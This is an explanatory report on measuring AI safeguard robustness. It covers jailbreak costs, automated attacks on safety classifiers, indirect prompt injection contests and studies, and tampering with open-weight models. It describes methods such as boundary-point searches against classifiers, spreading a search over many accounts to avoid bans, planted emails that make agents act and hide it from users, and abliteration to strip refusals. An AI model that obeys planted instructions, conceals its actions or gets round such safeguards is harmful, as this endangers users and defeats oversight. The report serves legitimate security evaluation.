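FAR.AI's clean result for Fable came about two weeks after Anthropic restored access to the model on 1 July. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government had restricted the model in June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, which was dealt with before access was restored. Also in June, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) concluded that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

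### A minimum standard

FAR.AI also proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found attack built from the 67 blocks reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues recommend separate filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that read the model's hidden reasoning or internal activity, and training the model to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's.

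FAR.AI acknowledges that meeting the standard does not show that a model is secure. Failing it is more informative, because other companies already use defences that stop these attacks. The launch statement suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to direct limited testing budgets to the weakest models and subjects.

FAR.AI responsibly gave the companies an unredacted report before publication, but a company could now patch the 67 blocks without becoming much harder to break in other ways. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change.

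New models have appeared since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices because they don't show whether any one attack works across a whole subject.

### AISI's automated attack

FAR.AI's lower bound does not apply to attackers who adapt. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack on classifiers that Zhu and colleagues later used in their tests. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials from November 2025, both on biological misuse. The attack defeated the Constitutional Classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 660,000 queries, which cost about $330,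 and the classifier that screens inputs to GPT-5 after 800,000 queries, which cost about $210. AISI could see only whether each query was blocked.

The researchers then asked biology questions they had not used in the search, and scored the answers by how many specific technical details they contained. Both systems scored 0% without the attack. With it, Anthropic's system averaged 25.5%, or 68% with simple extra prompting, and OpenAI's averaged 75.6%. These averages leave out empty answers, so a typical attempt would have yielded less. But an attacker can try again, and when the researchers took the best of 50 attempts at each question, the averages were 80.4% for Anthropic's system (with the extra prompting) and 94.3% for OpenAI's.

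The $330 covers only the queries. AISI spent months developing the attack, which also used a jailbreak that a person had already found to get past the model's own refusals. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. At a salary of $200,000 a year, four weeks of the researcher's time would cost about $15,000, nearly fifty times the cost of the queries. However, a criminal group would have to pay for this work only once and could then reuse the software against other systems.

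AISI's accounts were also exempt from bans. Suppose that the classifiers flag half of the 660,000 queries and that the company closes an account after 100 flags. The attacker would then need 3,300 accounts. At $10 each to set up, they would cost $33,000, a hundred times as much as the queries. These figures are invented, but they show how much bans could add to the price of a jailbreak.

Anthropic's classifiers had previously resisted human attackers well. In a public challenge, the company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an earlier version. Over seven days, participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats with the system. Four got harmful answers to the eight target questions, and only one found a fully universal jailbreak.

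AISI's attack used about twice as many queries as all the participants' chats together. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants because they had to break the whole system themselves, while AISI started with a jailbreak for the model. Still, Anthropic confirmed that AISI's attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty programme. Surviving thousands of hours of human attacks is good evidence that a system resists the methods people tried, but much weaker evidence that it resists methods invented later.

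Both companies have replicated the attack and developed defences against it. Anthropic has described a successor to its classifiers, Constitutional Classifiers++, which Timm and colleagues cite as an example of monitoring a model's internal activity. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough, because the attack is a general search method that can be used to find new weaknesses after a patch. It recommends monitoring patterns across many queries, because the search for a jailbreak produces an enormous number of blocked requests, even though the finished jailbreak may get past the classifier undetected.

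This kind of monitoring also has limits. An attacker may spread the search over many accounts, so the company has to recognise that the accounts are linked. People who copy a finished jailbreak never do the search, so the company has to detect the original search early, or find and block the finished jailbreak quickly.

### Three verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol appears weak in OpenAI's later comparison with GPT-6 Astra, strong in FAR.AI's test and breakable in AISI's.

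| Test | Target | Subjects | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fixed prompts | The model without classifiers | Cyber and high-risk biology | Prompts that attacker models wrote to beat GPT models | Refused 59% in cyber and 5.8% in one biology set |
| FAR.AI's search | The public system with its filters | Five subjects, including cyber and biology | 1,500 static attacks | No universal jailbreak |
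| AISI's expert tests | The system before launch, with inside information | Cyber | Attacks developed against the system in several rounds | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |

The safeguards account for much of the difference between OpenAI's scores and FAR.AI's result. OpenAI tested the model alone, as it says it did for the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant, while FAR.AI's attacks also had to get past the filters. When FAR.AI sent its biology requests without a jailbreak, the filters stopped 80.6% of the more technical half and all of the rest before the model wrote anything. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, without these outer safeguards, Sol's answers occasionally included potentially hazardous information.

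In chemistry, by contrast, the filters stopped almost none of the plain requests, and the model refused them itself. So the 5.8% score doesn't mean that Sol answers most dangerous questions.

The two tests also use different measures of success. In OpenAI's cyber test, 41% of the prompts got past the model. An attack with that success rate would fall short of FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

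FAR.AI and AISI both tested Sol with its outer safeguards and covered cyber misuse. But AISI's experts had inside information and could change an attack after each failure, while FAR.AI's attacks stayed fixed. AISI also tested Sol before its launch on 9 July, and OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before FAR.AI began testing in the week of 13 July.

FAR.AI's $14,200 bound is compatible with AISI's results because it applies to an attacker who draws static attacks from FAR.AI's collection. A skilled person, especially one with inside information, could spend less. For example, if an expert charges $200 an hour and finds a jailbreak in five hours, the labour costs $1,000.

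In August OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT with the same safeguards, but kept the July version in its Codex and Work products. FAR.AI tested Sol before the August version existed, so its result may not apply to the version ChatGPT users got later.

### What an institute could repeat with ordinary accounts

A small institute could repeat most of FAR.AI's test, which used only publicly available access. The first stage takes 60,000 prompts per model (1,500 attacks on each of 40 requests). Testing several models would probably cost tens of thousands of dollars in fees, judging by the spending on Grok and Gemini.

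The staff would be harder to find than the money. FAR.AI's report lists fifteen contributors, and two outside companies supplied specialists to review the more technical requests. Government bodies and AI safety institutes can ask FAR.AI for the unredacted report, which would save them some of this work. They would still need people who can write new attacks and check the grader, especially in biology.

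If the institute found a universal jailbreak for $300 in such a test, that would be strong evidence that an outsider with similar tools could find one too, and the company couldn't object that the testers had inside information. If the institute found none, the result would support only a lower bound like FAR.AI's, for one collection of static attacks. The institute would need an exemption from bans and months of specialist work to repeat AISI's automated attack, and the company's cooperation to repeat the expert tests.

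OpenAI lists account-level signals and enforcement among the safeguards for GPT-5.6, but a tester whose accounts are exempt can't find out how quickly a ban would come. With the company's consent, an institute could instead send forbidden requests from ordinary accounts and record how many get through before the company closes each account. The same test could show whether the company links several accounts that are running a single search. It would cost little, and it would help to estimate what AISI's $330 attack would cost somebody without an exemption.

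## Hijacking of AI agents

Someone asks an AI assistant to report anything urgent in an inbox. One email looks like an advertisement but contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant obeys, the user gets a reassuring summary and misses the deadline. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this scenario in a public contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

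Hijacking works because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside content, such as an email, as one stretch of text. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* treats this as a new case of an old security problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Companies train their models to rank instructions by source, so that text in an email counts for less than the user's request. But this ranking is a learned tendency that can fail, so testers have to find out how often it does.

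Hijacking an agent also takes less access than jailbreaking a closed model. A jailbreaker needs an account, which the company can shut down. A hijacker only has to put text where someone else's agent will read it, and can send the same email to a million people.

### Tailored attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

CAISI published its study in January 2025. The agents ran on Anthropic's October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking.

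The staff used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. In each test, the agent gets an ordinary task and comes across text containing an attacker's instructions to do something else. The hijacking counts as successful if the agent completes the attacker's task.

CAISI spent several days fixing bugs in the framework and adding more serious attacks. In these, the attacker tried to make the agent download and run an untrusted program on the user's computer, hand over all of the user's cloud files, or send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. All three kinds of attack frequently worked.

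The strongest attack that came with the framework succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks against this model using a random subset of the workspace tasks. On the remaining tasks, their best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's setup.

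The new Sonnet resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor did. A few specialists showed that hijacking was not becoming a minor problem, though someone who ran only the older attacks would have concluded that it was.

CAISI also tested repeated attacks. For five of the attackers' tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt in every case had had the same 57% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would have succeeded practically every time. So the cases must have differed a lot, and in about a fifth of them all 25 attempts failed.

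The five tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. CAISI argued that testers should report each task separately, and it did not combine them into a severity score. The ransom attack rarely worked but would do great damage, while the attack that ran a malicious program was both successful and dangerous.

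Two agents with the same average attack success rate can differ greatly in expected harm. Suppose the email attack succeeds against one agent 90% of the time and the ransom attack 10% of the time, while each succeeds against another agent 50% of the time. Both agents average 50%. If the email attack does 1 unit of harm and the ransom attack does 100, the expected harm from trying each attack once is 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 units for the first agent and 0.5 + 50 = 50.5 for the second. The weights are a matter of judgement, but a plain average also uses weights, since it treats the two attacks as equally harmful.

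### Two software flaws and a hijacking

In July 2025 CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a commercial product that can browse the web and use a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the test. CAISI's team used early access to learn how the system was built and later attacked the released version.

The team found two previously unknown security flaws. The product's other protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but the team got past those protections by hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

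The team needed both people who could find flaws in ordinary software and people who knew how to mislead a model to find this attack. Security engineers working alone might have dismissed the two flaws as unexploitable, as CAISI's team did at first. Testers running simulated hijackings would have missed the flaws, because a simulation doesn't contain the product's real code. The team also used ChatGPT Agent to help look for the flaws.

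OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Companies can often repair software flaws this quickly because an engineer can find the faulty code and change it. A model's tendency to obey planted text comes from its training and is much harder to remove. The repair stopped this attack but left that tendency in place, so a new software flaw could make hijacking just as dangerous again. OpenAI's account does not give the number of trials behind the 50% figure or the hours the team spent, so readers can learn little from it about how hard such an attack is to find.

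### Two public contests

A small government team can think of only a limited number of attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests in which members of the public attack agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. UK AISI and several AI companies sponsored it, and the prizes totalled $171,800.

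Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. They tried to make the agents leak private information, adopt harmful goals, produce prohibited content or take forbidden actions. In one scenario, the attacker had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun, even though its instructions stated that the user was 14. The organisers hid the models' names. An automated judge scored each submission, and experts from the institutes were available to settle difficult appeals.

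The participants made about 1.8 million attempts. About 62,000 worked, and they succeeded at least once against every model. Indirect attacks, planted in material the agent read, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. For attacks seeking forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Zou and colleagues calculated these rates per user session. The overall success rate per attempt was about 3.4%, presumably because a session could include many attempts.

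In *Our 2025 year in review*, UK AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), described the result as 62,000 vulnerabilities. That count is too high, because many successful attacks were variations on the same trick. One template, into which an attacker only had to insert the harmful request, worked for 58% of the target behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The later contest, held at the end of 2025, covered only indirect attacks. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 succeeded. In the 41 scenarios, the agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The attacker controlled one piece of text, such as an email or a comment in a file, and could see the conversation up to that point.

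An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and did not reveal it in the final answer to the user. A program checked the action, and an AI judge scored the answer. Requiring concealment is sensible because a user who sees that something went wrong may be able to undo it, but it also lowers the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, 8.5%, but it carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer revealed the action in roughly half of those.

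Attackers hijacked every model at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. About 12,000 attacks on it succeeded 0.5% of the time, and attackers hijacked it in 13 of 37 scenarios, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so there was no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

Gray Swan then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 of these that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. An institute with little time could attack the most resistant model first and reuse whatever works on the others. Testing a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones would make it look safer than it is. However, 44 attacks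 is a small sample, and participants sometimes adapted an attack from one model to another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer.

### Capability and resistance to hijacking

The UK AI Security Institute took its figure for the weak link between capability and robustness (R² = 0.097) from the first contest. In the second contest, which covered 13 models, the correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA, a science benchmark, was −0.31. Squaring this gives an R² of 0.096, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in both contests.

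With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29. The data are therefore consistent with either a fairly strong tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better or a weak tendency for them to resist worse. Capability still can't substitute for a hijacking test, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

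Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones resisted hijacking better. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues think that a company's training methods matter more than capability, which would explain both this pattern and the large differences between companies.

### What a contest buys an institute

The second contest had $40,000 in prizes, or about $4.60 per successful attack, compared with about $2.80 in the first. The full cost also included building the scenarios, running the models and checking the results, but an institute could hardly hire hundreds of red-teamers for a similar amount.

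An institute also gets data that the companies don't. Gray Swan gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, but gave UK AISI and CAISI the full set. CAISI writes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own tests. It had earlier found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones.

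A contest like this doesn't test the product that customers use. In the second contest, Gray Swan asked companies to switch off filters that would normally run around the model, and it disabled step-by-step reasoning in most models. Both choices may have made the agents easier to hijack. The attackers also knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which few real attackers would know. However, they had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over several messages. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, but attackers more skilled than the participants could exceed those rates.

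The activity was also concentrated in a small group, with the 50 most active people accounting for about 88% of it. For four of the five most widely applicable attack templates, a single person supplied all the examples. Because the scenarios were simulated, participants could not have found an attack chain like the one CAISI used against ChatGPT Agent.

Companies now use attacks from the contests to test new models. The start-up Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Gray Swan's prompt injection arena among its outside tests before release, along with a public bug bounty. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, the company announced a new challenge in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, its largest pool so far.

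### No successes in 2,638 attempts

OpenAI's results look very different for its "dots", which are agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra and handle recurring work across email, text messages and Slack. An agent that reads every incoming email gives hijackers many chances, so OpenAI tested dots with simulated email before launch.

The attacker was a version of GPT-Red, an AI model that OpenAI trained to find such attacks. It wrote an email, saw how the agent responded, and rewrote the email to try again on a fresh copy of the agent. OpenAI ran 100 of these chains of attempts, and none of the 2,638 valid attempts succeeded. In another test, each of 100 simulated mailboxes received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded.

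If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success, p, is about 3/n, because the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5% at about that value. For 2,638 attempts, the bound is 0.11%.

But the attempts in a chain were not independent, because each chain contained about 26 versions of an email aimed at the same scenario. If the agent resists one version, it will probably resist a slightly different one for the same reason. A more cautious analysis treats only the 100 chains as independent, which gives an upper bound of about 3%.

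| Test | What counts as independent | Number without a success | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One email, refined repeatedly | Each attempt | 2,638 | 0.11% per attempt |
| One email, refined repeatedly | Each chain | 100 | 3% per chain |
| Mailbox of 500 emails | Each attack email | 16,600 | 0.018% per email |
| Mailbox of 500 emails | Each mailbox | 100 | 3% per mailbox |

The two bounds for the first test are consistent. If attempts are independent and each has a 0.11% chance of success, a chain of 26 has about a 3% chance of at least one success. The difference between the bounds matters when attempts in a chain tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, nearly any attack would work in up to 3% of scenarios and none would work in the rest, so a single attempt in a randomly chosen scenario could also have up to a 3% chance of success.

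Even the lower figure leaves a risk from repeated attacks. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per independent attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63). An agent that vulnerable would still have had about a 7% chance of resisting all 2,638 of OpenAI's attempts.

An attacker who doesn't care whose agent is hijacked can also send the same attack to many people's agents. The expected number of victims is the number of agents reached times the average chance of success, whether or not the attempts are independent. If that chance is 0.01%, an email read by a million agents would hijack about 100 of them. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success.

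### An attacker that also trains the defender

These bounds apply only to the kind of attack that GPT-Red produces. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained the attacking model. OpenAI rewarded it when text it planted hijacked another model, and rewarded the defending models for resisting and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods.

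On scenarios from the second Gray Swan contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found more working attacks than people had. It also hijacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. If GPT-Red finds no working attack on a model, that is much stronger evidence of robustness than the failure of a list of old attacks.

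However, OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, including Astra, so any kind of attack that GPT-Red tends to overlook could be missing from both the training and the test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack GPT-Red hasn't considered. OpenAI tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6, on types of task and attack that it had kept out of training. The model resisted more than half of these attacks in every group, and 89% in the group where it did best, so what it learned in training carried over only partly.

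Human testers found weaknesses in how OpenAI's agents, called dots, handled sensitive information and asked users for confirmation. OpenAI changed the rules on when a dot must ask for permission, which stopped the problems in the scenarios it retested. It acknowledged that some known vulnerabilities remained, but considered the launch appropriate because they usually took a lot of preparation to exploit, needed very permissive instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce.

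Astra did less well in other tests. In OpenAI's wider set of GPT-Red attacks, 0.21% of indirect injections succeeded against the model, nearly twice the 0.11% bound for dots. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests in early 2026, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The zero for dots therefore applies to one product handling simulated email under its own rules about asking permission, and shouldn't be generalized to Astra.

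### Results from other testers in 2026

Other tests published in 2026 gave much higher rates. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (May 2026) includes indirect attacks on agents doing legal work. These succeeded about 58% of the time against GPT-5.4 and between 9.5% and 12.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the software that ran the agent. They succeeded 30.9% of the time against OSS-120B, a less capable model, which did better than GPT-5.4 only because it sometimes missed the planted text altogether. A tester should therefore also check whether the agent can do the user's task, because an agent that barely reads its documents is hard to hijack but not very useful.

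*INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark covering models from several families, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average when an AI model judged the results, and 15.4% when fixed rules were used to detect a hijacking. The judging method alone therefore changed the result by about four percentage points, which is more than the attack success rate against many models in the Gray Swan contest.

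In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) argued that contests with human attackers may be reaching their limit. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's arena now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether this meant that companies had solved prompt injection.

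The researchers built an attacker from teams of AI agents that work in parallel, share notes and see one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker planted text meant to make the target agent take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user was booking a tutoring session, and the text had to make the agent record health measurements. The attacker succeeded against models that had looked robust in the contests, and every model tested resisted less well as the attacking agents became more capable.

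Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals for their attacks, to separate a model's ability to ignore planted instructions from its ability to recognise danger. A model that follows a harmless instruction may still refuse to send money to a stranger. But they also point out that an attacker can sometimes build a harmful result out of harmless steps. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine jobs, but together they make a ransomware attack. The researchers also switched off Gemini's outer defences, so their results don't show how often the full product would fail.

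Developers of strong automated attackers mostly keep them private for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one, Siren, that others could reproduce, and it rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models. An institute that relied on Siren would measure low hijacking rates even for agents that a better attacker could hijack. To avoid this, it would have to build a stronger attacker itself or persuade a company to share one.

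## Models that anyone can download

An institute needs a lot of help from the company to test a closed model thoroughly, but it can download an open-weight model without asking anyone, run it on its own servers, inspect its internal activity and retrain it.

Every attacker can do the same, and the developer can't repair the copies people already have. When AISI reported jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed the product for all its users. DeepSeek or Moonshot, two Chinese companies that release open-weight models, could publish an improved version, but an attacker could keep the old one. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out that the developer also loses its monitoring, classifiers and account bans at release. Users can often train out the refusals that remain.

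### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4. Most of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, but CAISI also tested resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks.

In the hijacking tests, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

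The hijacking ratio doesn't show how often either group failed. Failure rates of 12% and 1% would give the same ratio as 96% and 8%, but a business might accept the first risk and not the second. The jailbreak figures are clearer, but the comparison was uneven. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran the models from local weights and not through the companies' services. CAISI could have done this only with DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have never released the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. It must have reached those two through a company's service, where filters may have blocked some requests. A comparison with gpt-oss alone would have been fairer, but CAISI's summary gives a single figure for the American models.

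The Trump administration presented the results as a national victory. Its AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The report also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. A reader could reasonably suspect CAISI of choosing tests that would make Chinese models look bad.

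CAISI has since answered part of this suspicion. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) stated that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than picking them by their results. However, that evaluation reported only capability and cost, so the commitment doesn't cover the security tests. Outsiders can download the same weights and run their own attacks, which is a better check on bias than any assurance from CAISI.

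FAR.AI did this within days. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged, so DeepSeek could have found that flaw by rerunning it.

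In a Just Security article, a writer who led AI diplomacy at the State Department calls American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". The writer says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the findings then remained unpublished inside the government. If officials decide which results to publish, they can bias the public record even when the tests are sound.

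### A bare model and a protected product

CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST published in December 2025, covered capability and censorship but not security. CAISI included security tests again in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which also gives the centre's clearest account of its methods. GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

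CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers. A badly configured model can look weaker than it is, so the staff first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. They then gave agents simulated emails, calendar events and documents with planted instructions. For each model, they tried 31 public hijacking attacks on a set of practice scenarios, then measured the best one's success on different scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

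An automated system then wrote attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The ranking is uncertain because the test used only one malicious task and one way of planting it, with five runs. Still, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, did fairly well, which counts against the idea that CAISI's tests always favour American companies.

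Results from the misuse tests were less consistent. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that had a clearly malicious purpose, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Its refusals apparently depended more on the stated purpose of a request than on the work itself, and an attacker can leave the purpose out. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

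In all these security tests, the closed models ran with the filters that public users get, while the open models ran without any. CAISI chose this setup because people who host an open model themselves would normally run it that way. The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding which model to install than for judging how well each company trained its model. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's own online service might give different results.

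CAISI did not test versions of the model modified to remove refusals, so it describes its misuse results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. One common way to remove refusals is abliteration, in which a user finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it.

An institute can learn a good deal about hijacking by testing an open-weight model as released, because the person running the agent is the victim and has no reason to remove its defences. A user who wants to misuse the model has a strong reason to remove them, so to learn about misuse the institute has to test a tampered version as well.

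### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint assessment on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have changed its plans. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or carrying out offensive operations in the tests.

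How much it matters that anyone can download a model depends on what the model can do. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and attackers faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

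The institutes had turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers would have run into those filters, so Kimi K3 might have been the more useful hacking tool for a criminal without a working jailbreak, despite its lower score.

The assessment also gives no jailbreak or hijacking rates, and the institutes ran only some cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. UK AISI found similarly weak safeguards when it tested open models that summer. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but UK AISI got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

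Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted to complete security assessments and strengthen the safeguards first, and would offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. About a month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against protected Claude models.

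Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models. They also compared an open model with a protected product, as CAISI had done. But the weakness they describe doesn't depend on that comparison, and attackers have options besides jailbreaks. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. An attacker could then use the model without a jailbreak and copy it for others at almost no cost.

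### How to test a safeguard against tampering

A tester can measure this kind of weakness by attacking the weights directly. The usual method is to train the model further on material chosen to undo the safeguard. The tester first measures how well the protected model does at a dangerous task, or at a harmless stand-in for one, and measures an unprotected model of the same kind for comparison. The tester then trains the protected model for a fixed number of steps, stopping at intervals to repeat the measurement. The share of the lost ability that has come back after t steps is

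r(t) = (s(t) − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

Here s₀ is the protected model's score before the attack, s(t) is its score after t steps, and s₁ is the unprotected model's score. If these scores are 30%, 45% and 60%, r is 0.5, which means the attacker has recovered half of the ability the safeguard removed. A safeguard is durable if r stays low until the attack costs nearly as much as training a new model without the safeguard.

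A tester who picks poor training data or stops training too early will overestimate the safeguard, just as a tester who uses only old jailbreaks will. Testers should try several datasets and training settings, and report the number of steps, the amount of data and the cost with the final score. The test can also create a dangerous model, so an institute has to protect the altered weights at least as carefully as the training data.

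Refusals usually do badly in such tests. The dangerous knowledge is still in the model, so the attacker only has to remove the refusals. Developers have tried to make refusals and similar defences harder to train away, but other researchers have generally overcome these methods within a few hundred training steps.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. An attacker then has to train the model on that material, which should take more data and computing power than training it to stop refusing.

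*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this idea by filtering material related to biological weapons out of language models' training data. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words), roughly as much text as 2,000 long books. This attack used papers on biological risk that experts had labelled, according to a summary of the study by the research group EleutherAI. The filter also removed a good deal of harmless text, but the models kept most of their ordinary performance.

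This is far better than a few hundred steps, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them in the prompt. An attacker who has the right papers could have the model read and apply them without any retraining. The researchers found that filtering complemented circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful material. But circuit-breaking is another trained defence, so an attacker with the weights can try to train it away.

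Filtering may be less durable in models that work with proteins or genomes. In October 2026 UK AISI published a study of filtering as a safeguard for open-weight protein models. It found that filtering can weaken a model's dangerous abilities while largely sparing the useful ones, but that someone with the weights may be able to restore the dangerous ones by fine-tuning.

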